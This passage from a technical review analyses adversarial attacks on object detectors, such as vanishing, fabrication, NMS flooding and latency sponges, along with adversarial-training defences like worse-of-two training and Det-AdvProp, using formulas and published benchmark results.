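| SSD300, *TOG* | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD300, companion paper | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN, companion paper | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

The vanishing scores are nearly identical in the two papers, as the algebra predicts for YOLOv3. Fabrication became much more damaging, especially on SSD300, where the score fell from 7.34 to 0.57. The two SSD300 models are not quite the same, but the steady vanishing scores suggest that the new formula caused most of the drop. Removing the box and class terms made the attack stronger, perhaps because they had required different changes to the same pixels than the objectness term did.

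SSD300 keeps more of its accuracy under vanishing attacks than the other two detectors. The confidence threshold may be part of the reason. The Faster R-CNN in the companion paper reports only detections above 0.70 by default, so an object vanishes once its score drops below that. SSD's original design keeps anything above 0.01, so a low-confidence detection of a real object can still count towards average precision.

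Least-likely targets are harder to reach than most-likely ones, but they lower mAP more in every row. Chow and colleagues found that with least-likely targets, the attack gave less than 80% of objects the chosen label but gave nearly all of them some wrong label. With most-likely targets, most of the mistakes were the intended ones. Average precision doesn't depend on which wrong label an object gets, so the least-likely attack lowers it more despite being less controllable.

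The untargeted whole-loss attack was among the strongest, reducing YOLOv3's score to 0.56 and SSD300's to 0.86, but its effects varied from image to image. In four example images given to Faster R-CNN, the detector reported false objects in three and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats. On the same Faster R-CNN, the whole-loss attack reduced the score to 2.64, compared with 3.56 for DAG and 4.78 for R-AP. It took 1.7 seconds per image, against 8.0 for DAG and 4.0 for R-AP. Nguyen and colleagues cite times of a minute or more for DAG and R-AP, so running time depends heavily on the setup.

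Chow and colleagues trained a single perturbation on 12,800 images to make objects vanish from any picture. It lowered YOLOv3's score from 83.43 to 14.16 and SSD300's from 78.09 to 31.80, smaller drops than attacks tailored to each image caused. Training the perturbation took eight hours for a smaller YOLOv3, but adding it to an image took about a thousandth of a second.

### Different failures with the same score

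Vanishing attacks lower recall because the detector misses real objects, while fabrication attacks lower precision because it reports many false ones. Nguyen and colleagues link mislabeling to both false positives and false negatives, which is more accurate than Chow and colleagues' description of it as an attack on precision. When DAG makes a detector label a dog as a sheep, for example, the detector misses the dog and reports a false sheep.

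Average precision compresses all of this into one number. Take a test set with ten dogs and three attacks that each leave an average precision of 10% for dogs:

| Failure | What the detector reports | Recall | Precision, all classes | Average precision for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | One dog, correctly | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Fabrication | All ten dogs, with nine false dogs ranked ahead of each | 100% | 10% | 10% |
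| Mislabeling | One dog correctly, and nine dogs as cats | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A car with the first detector would run into nine of the ten dogs. With the second, it would brake constantly for dogs that are not there. With the third, it might well brake at the right times, since every animal has a box around it.

The result in the fabrication row depends on how the detections are ranked by score. If all 90 false dogs scored lower than the ten real ones, precision would stay at 100% through the last real dog, so average precision would also be 100%. False boxes lower average precision only when they outrank correct ones. An attack can therefore add many low-confidence boxes and hardly affect the benchmark score.

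Chow and colleagues use better measures. They count the detections at various confidence thresholds and find far fewer under vanishing attacks, far more under fabrication attacks and almost the same number under mislabeling attacks. They also define a success rate for each type of attack. A vanishing attack succeeds on an object if no box in the attacked output, whatever its label, overlaps the original box enough. A mislabeling attack succeeds if a box is still in place and has the intended wrong label. The test for fabrication is much looser, since an attack succeeds on an image if the detector reports even one more object than before.

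*Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) presents a more precise attack that adds an object of a chosen class at a chosen position, rather than many false boxes. The attack weights the network's features by their importance for that class and for that location. In one example on YOLOv5, a false cat appeared only when the attack used both weights.

### Flooding the output through NMS

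TOG's fabricated boxes still have to pass through NMS. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) is designed to get around this by giving candidate boxes high scores and making them too small to overlap.

In the earlier example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels with centres 20 pixels apart had an IoU of 0.67, so NMS would delete one of them. If both shrink to 20 by 20 pixels around the same centres, they only touch at the edge, so their IoU is 0 and NMS keeps both.

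Wang and colleagues tried three losses. All of them push a candidate's score, its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, towards 1. To stop boxes from overlapping, one loss lowers the IoU of every pair directly, while another shrinks the boxes and moves their centres apart. The simplest one only shrinks them:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left[ (s_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2 \right]$$

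Here $s_i$ is the score, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are the box's width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The sum covers the $n$ candidates whose top class is the one under attack, and with several classes the attack averages over the classes. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates per image, and so nearly 57 million pairs, which means the IoU version requires a lot of computation. On ten test images, the simplest loss was the fastest and most successful. At the strongest setting it worked on 40% of the images, while the other two failed on all ten. It still took about 22 minutes per image, which is far too long for training.

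Even at the weakest setting, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false, and at strong settings the share reached 99.9%. The mAP, originally between 45 and 59, fell to at most 17.8 at the weakest settings and to 0 at all others. Changing the NMS threshold made little difference. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did no better, because there was almost no overlap left to penalize.

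Daedalus counts as a fabrication attack, but its loss should also cause real objects to go missing, because it shrinks their boxes along with all the others. If a dog's true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box of 20 by 20 inside it has an IoU of only 0.04 with the true box. A benchmark would record the dog as missed, although a person would see a small box on it with the right label.

### Slowing the detector down

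Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used the same weakness to slow the detector down. A YOLO network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, so its running time hardly varies. But NMS takes longer when more candidates score high enough to reach it and when each round deletes fewer of them.

Their loss has three parts. Let $T$ be the confidence threshold (0.25 in their tests), $F$ the set of candidates that pass it, and $s_i$ a candidate's objectness multiplied by its score for a chosen class, such as "car". Let $D$ be the set of boxes that the detector reports on the clean image, and $u_j$ the highest IoU between box $j$ of that set and any box it reports on the attacked image. The attack lowers

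$$\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i \notin F}(T - s_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} w_i h_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda_3}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}(1 - u_j)$$

The first part raises the scores of candidate boxes above the threshold, the second shrinks the boxes that pass it, and the third preserves the original detections. The same perturbation works on all images, so an attacker could add it to live video.

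In the worst case, no boxes overlap and each round of NMS removes only the box it has just kept. Shapira and colleagues' description of NMS implies that $n$ candidates then require $(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. The running time is therefore quadratic in the number of candidates, not factorial as they state. For 9,000 candidates, this is about 40 million comparisons, compared with 3,160 for the 80 or so in an ordinary driving image.

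Slowing the detector more makes the attack less stealthy, because the detector misses more of the original objects. In one setting, about 9,000 candidates reached NMS in a small YOLOv5, and NMS took 13 milliseconds instead of 2.2. The detector still found 77% of the original objects, and its total time per image rose by 45%. With a larger perturbation and no attempt to preserve the original objects, 19,200 candidates reached NMS, which took 37 milliseconds, and the detector found only 18% of the original objects. The paper's most striking result, a drop from about 40 to 16 video frames per second, comes from this second setting, so it does not show that an attacker can slow a detector that much while leaving its detections intact.

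The third part of the loss also affects where the false boxes appear. In driving scenes, the perturbation filled the sides of the image, where there are few real objects, but not the centre. VOC photographs have no such regular layout, and the stealthy setting produced only 3,000 candidates on them. *Groundswell*, a later attack, uses masks to steer false objects into areas where they interfere least. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the attack raised the number of candidates on the same small YOLOv5 from 101 to about 19,000 while preserving the original detections.

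Average precision might not reflect much of this damage. The first part of the loss stops acting on a candidate once its score passes 0.25, so many false cars should score near that threshold and rank below the real ones. The same survey notes that because the attack preserves the original detections, no collapse in accuracy reveals it. But the final output still contains the false boxes, and anyone who looked at it would notice thousands of tiny cars along the edge of a road.

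### Transformer detectors

Many transformer detectors lack the NMS step and the objectness score that these attacks exploit. They still have classification and box-regression losses, and Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attack both with a method called AFOG. It builds the attacked image from two maps of the same size as the original:

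$$x' = \Pi(x + A \odot P)$$

$P$ is an ordinary perturbation that starts as random noise within the budget, and $A$ is a map of weights that all start at 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each pixel's perturbation by its weight. At each step, the attack updates both maps with the gradient of the summed box and class losses. $P$ changes by the sign of its gradient, as in PGD, while $A$ concentrates the perturbation on the pixels where it has the most effect. These pixels are often on the objects but can be in the background, such as the sky above a boat.

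The vanishing version, AFOG-V, uses a target with no objects, as TOG does. In a DETR-style detector, the target class for every prediction is then "no object". No boxes are matched, so the box-regression loss drops out and AFOG-V is in effect a pure classification attack. The fabrication version, AFOG-F, uses all of the detector's predictions as the target, including those it would normally discard for low confidence, and sets their scores to 1. The attack then changes the image to try to make the detector report all of these predictions with high confidence.

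Yahn and colleagues tested twelve transformer detectors on COCO with a budget of 0.031 and ten steps. These are the mAP scores for five of them:

| Detector | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V (vanishing) | AFOG-F (fabrication) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, smaller backbone | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
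| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

AFOG-V, the vanishing version, did more damage than the general attack on eleven of the twelve detectors, and by more than 20 points on DETA. This is evidence that a simple goal can work better than a sum of losses. AFOG-V also beat the fabrication version on eleven detectors. This may be because these detectors output a fixed and fairly small number of predictions, so they can produce fewer false boxes than YOLOv3, which has 10,647 candidates.

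Removing the weight map made AFOG about 15% less effective on average, so a plain gradient attack on the same losses achieves most of AFOG's effect. This comparison is more useful than the one with older attacks such as DAG, which left DETR at 28.6, because those perturbations came from a different detector and had to transfer. On YOLOv3, AFOG was weaker than TOG.

Failed AFOG attacks usually missed the main subject of the picture. In one case, the weight map concentrated on a distant person at the edge, and the detector reported many false objects there while still finding the subject. In successful attacks, the detector's self-attention, which relates parts of an image to one another, no longer linked a point on an elephant to the rest of the elephant. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that this breakdown in attention is a by-product of attacking the detection loss, and instead attacks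 the attention directly.

### Which losses produce which outcome

The loss an attack targets can depend on how the detector represents background. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, adapted TOG to five detectors. To make an object vanish, they attack the objectness loss in YOLOv3 but the classification loss in SSD and RetinaNet, where background is one of the classes. Faster R-CNN has both losses, so they attack objectness in its first stage and classification in its second. To change an object's label, they attack the classification loss in every detector.

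Li and Shafto also show that the false answer can leave out a single object instead of being an empty list. They change only the pixels of a different object, so that the attacker can deny having meant to hide anything. A sticker on a bench, for example, might make a car miss a stop sign. Vanishing succeeded more often than mislabeling on all five detectors. Li and Shafto had expected this, because background covers everything outside the 80 COCO classes and is therefore an easier target than one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks clearly beat untargeted ones only on YOLOv3. On RetinaNet and the two-stage detectors, the untargeted attack on all losses did as well or better. AFOG-V's results might suggest otherwise, but the problem here is much harder because the attack could not change the target object's own pixels.

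The table below puts the outcomes together. The fabrication entry for detectors without objectness follows from reversing the vanishing attack.

| Outcome | With an objectness score | With a background class instead | Main effect | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Lower the objectness loss for an empty answer | Lower the classification loss for "background" everywhere | Recall falls | TOG, AFOG-V |
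| Fabrication | Raise the same objectness loss | Raise the same classification loss | Precision falls | TOG, AFOG-F |
| Fabrication through NMS | Raise scores and shrink boxes | The same, using class scores | Precision falls, and often recall | Daedalus |
| Mislabeling | Lower the loss for wrong labels and unchanged boxes | The same | Both fall | TOG |
| Misplaced boxes | Raise the box-regression loss | The same | Both fall once the IoU drops below the threshold | Box-loss PGD |
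| Slowdown | Lift candidates just over the threshold and shrink them | The same, using class scores | NMS takes longer | Phantom Sponges |

The box-regression loss has a small role in these attacks. Vanishing attacks don't use it, and mislabeling attacks use it to keep the boxes in place. Daedalus and Phantom Sponges change the boxes, but they use a penalty on box size instead of the detector's own regression loss.

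Vanishing and fabrication can come from the same loss with opposite signs, so the name of a loss is a poor guide to which errors an attack will cause. Classification-loss PGD on SSD acts on background candidates as well as matched ones, so it can make objects vanish, appear and change label in one image, in proportions that the loss does not fix. Choosing this loss for adversarial training therefore does not determine which of these errors the detector will learn to resist.

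## The case for attacking each loss separately and training on the worse result

Zhang and Wang attack the classification loss and the box-regression loss separately, which gives two attacked versions of every training image, and train on whichever version has the higher total loss. They argue against deciding in advance whether the attack should raise one loss, the other or their sum. Their method was one of the first attempts to extend adversarial training from image classifiers to detectors, and later researchers regularly use it as a baseline.

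An attack on either the classification loss or the box-regression loss harms both tasks, so both attacks can produce useful training images. The two attacks also change many pixels in opposite directions, so attacking the sum of the losses may be a poor compromise.

### How the two losses interact

Zhang and Wang tested whether attacking one loss also harms the other task, using single-step attacks with a budget of 8 on an ordinary SSD. Average precision mixes labels and positions, so they measured the two tasks separately, before NMS. For candidates whose default boxes overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.5, they computed the share with the correct class and the average IoU between the predicted boxes and the real objects. Attacking either loss lowered both measures.

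This helps explain why the box-loss attack cuts AP50 almost to zero, since some of the damage comes from wrong labels. The attack probably affects the labels through the shared backbone. NMS cannot be the cause, because the measurements were taken before it. The experiment covers only an undefended detector, and the effect on labels could be weaker or stronger after adversarial training.

Zhang and Wang then plotted the gradient of the classification loss against the gradient of the box-regression loss for every pixel value in an image. If both gradients changed the image in the same way, the points would lie along a diagonal. The points were scattered, with some agreement between the gradients, and the two gradients covered different ranges of values.

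The invented numbers below show why this matters when FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient, attacks the sum.

| Pixel value | Classification gradient | Box gradient | Sum | Classification-loss step | Box-loss step | Whole-loss step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.9 | Up | Up | Up |
| 2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Up | Down | Up |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Down | Up | Down |
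| 4 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Down | Up | Up |

The whole-loss attack matches the classification-loss attack on three of the four values and the box-loss attack on two. It is mostly a classification attack, with a few pixels changed to increase the box loss instead. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's size has no effect when each loss is attacked separately. When the two gradients are added together, however, the larger one usually determines the sign of the sum.

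Zhang and Wang also ran both attacks on one image from many random starting points and plotted the results in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. The two groups of attacked images partly overlapped, but each also covered a region that the other did not. This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence because it concerns a single image and distances on a t-SNE plot can be misleading.

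The method can be justified without the map. Nobody knows in advance which loss will produce the more harmful version of a given image, and the answer can change during training as the detector learns to resist one attack better than the other. The method therefore makes both versions of each image at each step and trains on the one with the higher total loss. Total loss is a reasonable basis for the comparison because training has to lower it. A perfect attack on the total loss would by definition find an image at least as harmful as either version, so the argument applies only to the imperfect attacks used in practice.

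### The algorithm

In the general formula for adversarial training, the attack searches every perturbation within the budget. Zhang and Wang replace this search with a choice between two images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{x' \in \{x'_{cls},\, x'_{box}\}} L_{det}(\theta, x', y)\ \right]$$

For each training image $x$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random image $\tilde{x}$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ around $x$.
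2. Take one FGSM step from $\tilde{x}$ to raise the classification loss: $x'_{cls} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{cls})\right)$.
3. Take one step from the same $\tilde{x}$ to raise the box-regression loss: $x'_{box} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{box})\right)$.
4. Compute the total loss of both images and keep the one with the higher total.
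5. Update the network's weights to lower the total loss on the images kept from the batch.

Because of the random start, some pixel values change by less than the full budget. With a budget of 8 levels, a value that starts 3 levels above the original and steps up by 8 would end at 11, so the projection $\Pi$ reduces the change to 8. A value that starts 5 levels below the original ends only 3 above it. On average, half the values reach the edge of the budget, and the mean change is 6 levels.

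The choice of attack applies to the whole image, so a dog and a car in the same photograph get the same kind. Li and colleagues later wrote the rule as if it took the larger loss for each object, but the original algorithm compares losses for the image as a whole.

Suppose this photograph has a classification loss of 1.0 and a box-regression loss of 0.5 before any attack. The table gives invented losses for its two attacked versions, early in training and later.

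| Stage | Attack | Classification loss | Box-regression loss | Total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Classification-loss | 4.2 | 0.9 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Early | Box-loss | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 | No |
| Later | Classification-loss | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | No |
| Later | Box-loss | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | Yes |

Each attack raises both losses, as in the SSD experiment, but has the largest effect on the loss it targets. Early in training, the classification-loss attack does more damage, so the detector trains on the images it produces. Later, the detector has become better at classifying objects correctly, and it trains on the box-loss attack's images, which now do more damage.

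The choice also depends on the weights in the total loss. If box regression counted double, the early totals would be 6.0 for the classification-loss attack and 6.2 for the box-loss attack, so the box-loss attack would be chosen instead. Attacking each loss separately therefore avoids the problem of scale in steps 2 and 3, but not in step 4. SSD's box-regression loss tends to be small compared with the classification loss from a confident wrong label, so the classification-loss attack may be chosen most of the time. Zhang and Wang do not report how often each attack was chosen.

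The extra computation is moderate when each attack takes one step. The algorithm adds a backward pass for each attack and a few forward passes, so training takes roughly three times as much computation. Ten-step attacks require much more. *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) reports 23 backward passes per update: ten for each attack, two for the comparison and one for the weights. The comparison needs only forward passes, so 21 would be enough.

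### The training comparison

Zhang and Wang trained four SSD detectors from scratch on the usual VOC training set, all with a budget of 8, and varied only the attack. They trained one detector on classification-loss attacks, one on box-loss attacks, one on attacks against the whole loss (which they call "task-agnostic") and one on the worse of the two single-loss attacks. They tested all four on clean images, on both single-loss attacks, and on DAG and R-AP, two attacks they hadn't used in training. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

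| Training attack | Clean images | Classification-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification-loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box-loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Whole-loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Worse of two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

An attacker can pick whichever attack works best, so the lowest score in each row matters most. The best evidence for worse-of-two training is that its lowest score is 28.5, compared with 21.8 for classification-only, 18.3 for whole-loss and 17.2 for box-only training. Worse-of-two training also has the highest average over the four attacks, 33.6, followed by classification-only training at 31.4.

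Worse-of-two training's lead over classification-only training comes almost entirely from the classification-loss attack, where it is 7.3 points ahead. In every other column, the two detectors are within 1.5 points of each other. Scores that close would be expected if the classification-loss version was chosen in most of the comparisons during training, but the 7.3-point gap would then be hard to explain. Chance differences between training runs could account for some of it, since the table gives only one detector per method.

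The whole-loss detector performs poorly, which Zhang and Wang attribute to the conflict between the gradients. However, much of its deficit is already present on clean images, where it scores 9.3 points below worse-of-two training. Its clean score is also lower than that of the classification-only detector, but attacks do not reduce it by a larger proportion. The whole-loss detector keeps 47% of its clean score under the classification-loss attack, 70% under the box-loss attack and 68% under DAG, while the classification-only detector keeps 47%, 69% and 60%.

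That weakness can be avoided. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) trained an SSD on ten-step attacks against the whole loss, and it scored 46.9 on clean images instead of 38.7. It was still fairly easy to attack, scoring 17.3 under a ten-step classification-loss attack and 31.0 under a ten-step box-loss attack. Their version of worse-of-two training scored 22.1 and 35.1 under the same attacks, with nearly the same clean score of 46.6. The comparison is not exact because that version used a faster training procedure.

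They also tried capping each of the two losses at 6 when computing the attack, so that neither could dominate the other. The scores under attack rose to 21.8 and 33.4, although the clean score fell to 43.0. This supports Zhang and Wang's diagnosis that an unbalanced sum makes a poor attack, and shows that the imbalance can be remedied without separating the losses.

The R-AP column adds little, because R-AP lowers the scores of three of the four detectors by at most 8.3 points, and the whole-loss detector scores higher under attack (40.8) than on clean images (38.7). The worse-of-two detector also scored higher under attack (49.1 to 49.5) than on clean images (48.0) when Zhang and Wang used perturbations made for other detectors. A likely reason is that the algorithm trains only on attacked images, so an image with a weak perturbation more closely resembles the detector's training data than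 a clean one does.

Later comparisons were less favorable to the method. When Li and colleagues retested it with stronger attacks, it performed about as well as whole-loss training. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) extended the rule with a third image made from the objectness loss. They found the two-image version slightly worse than whole-loss training on YOLOv4.

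### Why each detector is weaker against its own attack

Zhang and Wang note that box-only training gives a less robust detector than classification-only training but a higher clean score. They do not discuss that, in the same table, each detector does worse than the other against the attack it was trained on, which is the reverse of what adversarial training should produce. Under the classification-loss attack, the classification-only detector scores 21.8 and the box-only detector 23.7. Under the box-loss attack, the box-only detector scores 26.5 and the classification-only detector 32.2.

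The box-only detector's clean score is 5.2 points higher, which can explain half of this. Under the classification-loss attack, the two detectors keep almost the same share of their clean scores, 46% for box-only training and 47% for classification-only. But comparing shares widens the gap under the box-loss attack, where the box-only detector keeps 51% and the classification-only detector keeps 69%.

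Another possible cause is that the training attacks take only one step. A network can learn to resist one-step attacks without becoming much more robust, by making the gradient misleading near the starting point. An attack with more steps can then still succeed. The detector would have learned to do this for the loss it trained against, so it would look weakest against attacks on that loss.

Zhang and Wang's results offer some evidence against this. When they attacked the single-loss detectors with more steps, the scores stayed fairly stable, whereas the undefended SSD's score quickly fell towards zero. But Li and colleagues point out that the early tests of these defences used steps as large as the whole budget. With steps of 8 levels and a budget of 8, the attack can move a pixel value from one side of the original to the other but cannot adjust it finely, so adding steps does not make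 the attack much stronger and the test leaves the explanation open.

Results for detectors trained with multi-step attacks would help. Chen, Kung and Chen list both kinds of single-loss training with PGD and test them with ten-step attacks:

| Training attack | Clean images | Classification-loss attack | Box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification-loss only | 46.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 |
| Box-loss only | 51.9 | 14.6 | 27.9 |

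Here classification-only training wins under both attacks, which removes half of the puzzle. It is unclear which figures are new, because the clean scores match Zhang and Wang's exactly, and Chen, Kung and Chen write that they rebuilt the earlier method but also present its original results. Even so, the box-only detector scores 23.7 under the classification-loss attack in one paper and 14.6 in the other. This 9-point gap suggests that its narrow win in the first paper was not stable.

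In both papers, training on box-loss attacks protects less well against those same attacks than training on classification-loss attacks does. One explanation is that the box-loss attack produces weak training images. It gets almost no gradient from the smooth L1 loss when a box is already well placed, and it ignores background candidates. A weaker training attack would also explain why the detector trained only on box-loss attacks keeps the highest score of the four on clean images.

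The spillover between the tasks supports the same conclusion. If a box-loss attack lowers mAP partly by causing wrong labels, then a detector whose labels are harder to change has an advantage against it. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) reports that the classification-loss attack increases the classification loss much more than the box-loss attack increases the box-regression loss. On a detector trained with the worse-of-two method, the boxes also moved less than the labels changed. Boxes would then be harder to attack than labels, and training on box-loss attacks would mostly address the smaller weakness. No experiment has separated these explanations, for example by training both detectors several times with the same multi-step attack and measuring labels and boxes separately.

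### Other detectors, and the loss of clean accuracy

Zhang and Wang also applied worse-of-two training to SSDs with other backbones and to three other one-stage detectors. The scores ranged from 22.9 to 29.4 under DAG and from 39.1 to 48.7 under R-AP. Without a defence, the same detectors scored below 1 under DAG and below 9 under R-AP. On COCO, an SSD scored 16.5 under R-AP after the training and 2.8 without it. Because these experiments compare the method only with no defence, they show that adversarial training works on several kinds of detector but don't test whether picking the worse of two attacks is better than using one.

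Worse-of-two training substantially lowered the SSD's score on clean images, from 72.1 to 48.0 on VOC and from 39.8 to 27.8 on COCO. The detectors had particular trouble with small objects and classes that look alike.

To find the cause, Dong and colleagues took a detector trained with the worse-of-two method and trained it a little further on a batch of attacked images. This raised the loss on most clean images in another batch. Training on clean images also raised the loss on attacked ones, though by less, and lowered the loss on other clean images, as expected. The two kinds of image therefore require conflicting changes to the same weights. The detector also became less confident, typically scoring about 0.7 even on clean images. Dong and colleagues proposed using different filters for clean and attacked images, but this defence later failed under stronger attacks.

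### Det-AdvProp

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) use the same worse-of-two rule in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, but to raise accuracy on clean images. Their method, Det-AdvProp, treats attacked images as data augmentation, meaning altered copies of training images that give a network more varied examples.

At each step the detector trains on both the clean image and the attacked image. Clean and attacked images have separate batch normalization, a part of the network that rescales features by their mean and variance within the current batch. Attacked images have different statistics, so sharing one normalization would disturb how the network handles clean images. After training, engineers discard the normalization for attacked images, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than one trained without them. The attack can usually change each pixel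 value by at most 1 level out of 255, instead of 8.

Chen, Xie and colleagues tested the method on six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, from the small D0 to the much larger D5. They also varied the training attack. The scores below are mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "Clean" scores are for the COCO validation set, and "corrupted" scores are for the same set under 15 kinds of natural distortion, such as noise, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

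| Training attack | D3 clean | D3 corrupted | D4 clean | D4 corrupted | D5 clean | D5 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 28.8 | 49.3 | 30.1 | 51.3 | 31.4 |
| Box-loss only | 47.1 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 33.1 |
| Classification-loss only | 47.2 | 30.5 | 49.6 | 32.6 | 51.7 | 33.6 |
| Whole-loss | 47.1 | 30.4 | 49.6 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| Both images, each with its own normalization | 46.7 | 30.6 | 49.2 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
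| Worse of two | 47.6 | 30.8 | 49.8 | 32.8 | 51.8 | 33.7 |

The worse-of-two rule comes first in every column, a more consistent result than in the VOC table, but it beats whole-loss training by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. On corrupted images, training with any of the attacks gives most of the gain. Box-loss attacks again help the least there, as one would expect if they make weak training images. Keeping both attacked images did no better than keeping one, and scored up to 0.9 points lower on clean images. Chen, Xie and colleagues suspect that keeping both regularizes too strongly, meaning the detector no longer fits the clean images well.

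Extra computation alone does not explain the gain in clean accuracy. When Chen, Xie and colleagues trained D3 without attacks for three times as long, it reached 47.0, while Det-AdvProp reached 47.6. On the three smallest detectors, however, the ordinary untargeted attack lowered the clean score by 0.1 to 0.3 points. For these detectors they report a targeted version, which uses random wrong labels and raises the score by 0.3 to 0.4. They chose between the two versions by clean accuracy, so part of these small gains may come from picking the better of two results.

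Chen, Xie and colleagues also trained D3 with Zhang and Wang's original method at the same budget of 1, and it had a clean score of 45.3, compared with 46.8 for ordinary training. Det-AdvProp uses the same rule for choosing the attack but scored 2.3 points higher than Zhang and Wang's method. Among the methods in the table that keep a single attacked image, the choice of attack changes the clean score by at most 0.5. Whether adversarial training helps or harms clean accuracy therefore depends much more on the budget, the clean images and the normalization than on which loss the attack raises.

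Chen, Xie and colleagues did not test their detectors against adversarial attacks. Their robustness results cover natural distortions and a move to VOC images, where the gains were 0.2 to 0.8 points. There is little reason to expect detectors trained with a budget of 1 to withstand attacks with a budget of 8.

### Weighting the attack by class

Chen, Kung and Chen accept that the two losses can be out of balance but think the main imbalance is among objects and among classes. In an image with nine people and one dog, and equally many matched boxes for each object, the people supply nine tenths of the ordinary loss, so an attack may not affect the detection of the dog. Their class-aware attack averages the loss within each class and then across classes, which gives the dog half the weight. It also caps each object's losses at 6. The attack raises the classification and box-regression losses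 together, whereas Zhang and Wang wanted to attack them separately. On VOC, the resulting SSD scored 51.3 on clean images, 22.4 under the ten-step classification-loss attack and 36.7 under the box-loss attack, compared with 46.6, 22.1 and 35.1 for their version of worse-of-two training. A version with the caps but without the class weights did slightly better, at 51.8, 22.9 and 37.2, so the weights were not responsible for this lead. VOC images usually contain few classes, which leaves little to balance. On COCO, where images contain more classes, the class-aware detector scored 14.2 and 15.5 under the two attacks, compared with 10.0 and 14.0 for the version without class weights and 13.0 and 13.4 for worse-of-two training.

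## The case for attacking the objectness score

Zhang and Wang worked mainly with SSD, which has no objectness score, so their method attacks only the classification and box-regression losses. But YOLOv3 and its closest successors discard any box with an objectness score near zero, even if its class score is high. Choi and Tian therefore argue that adversarial training should include attacks on the objectness loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, use the same loss to defend against attacks that slow a detector by making NMS process many false boxes.

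### The attack on YOLOv4

Choi and Tian use FGSM or PGD to raise the objectness loss of YOLOv4. Like TOG's fabrication attack, this mostly produces false boxes.

The experiments compared the objectness attack with attacks on the other losses on two sets of road scenes: KITTI, with three classes, and COCO_traffic, a subset of COCO with eight. The table shows the mAP of an undefended YOLOv4 at an IoU of 0.5, under attacks with a budget of 8. PGD took ten steps of 1 level each.

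| Attack | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 80.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Box-loss | 69.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Classification-loss | 70.5 | 70.5 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| Whole-loss | 58.1 | 24.6 | 53.8 | 19.2 |
| Objectness | 52.8 | 24.3 | 53.7 | 19.0 |

Under PGD, the objectness attack beats the whole-loss attack by less than half a point. The whole loss includes the objectness loss, which seems to cause nearly all of the damage. These figures are a good reason to include objectness in an attack on YOLOv4, but only weak evidence for attacking it alone.

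The classification-loss and box-loss attacks are surprisingly weak. Similar attacks at the same budget cut the scores of SSD and Faster R-CNN to below 6, and TOG's mislabeling attack cut YOLOv3's to below 5. Some of the difference arises because SSD's classification loss includes background candidates while YOLOv4's does not, and because KITTI's three classes leave few wrong labels. But ten steps of PGD did hardly any more damage than one step of FGSM, although the same ten steps made the objectness attack far stronger. The two weak attacks may therefore have failed to find effective perturbations, and if so, the 45-point gap that Choi and Tian report on KITTI is too large.

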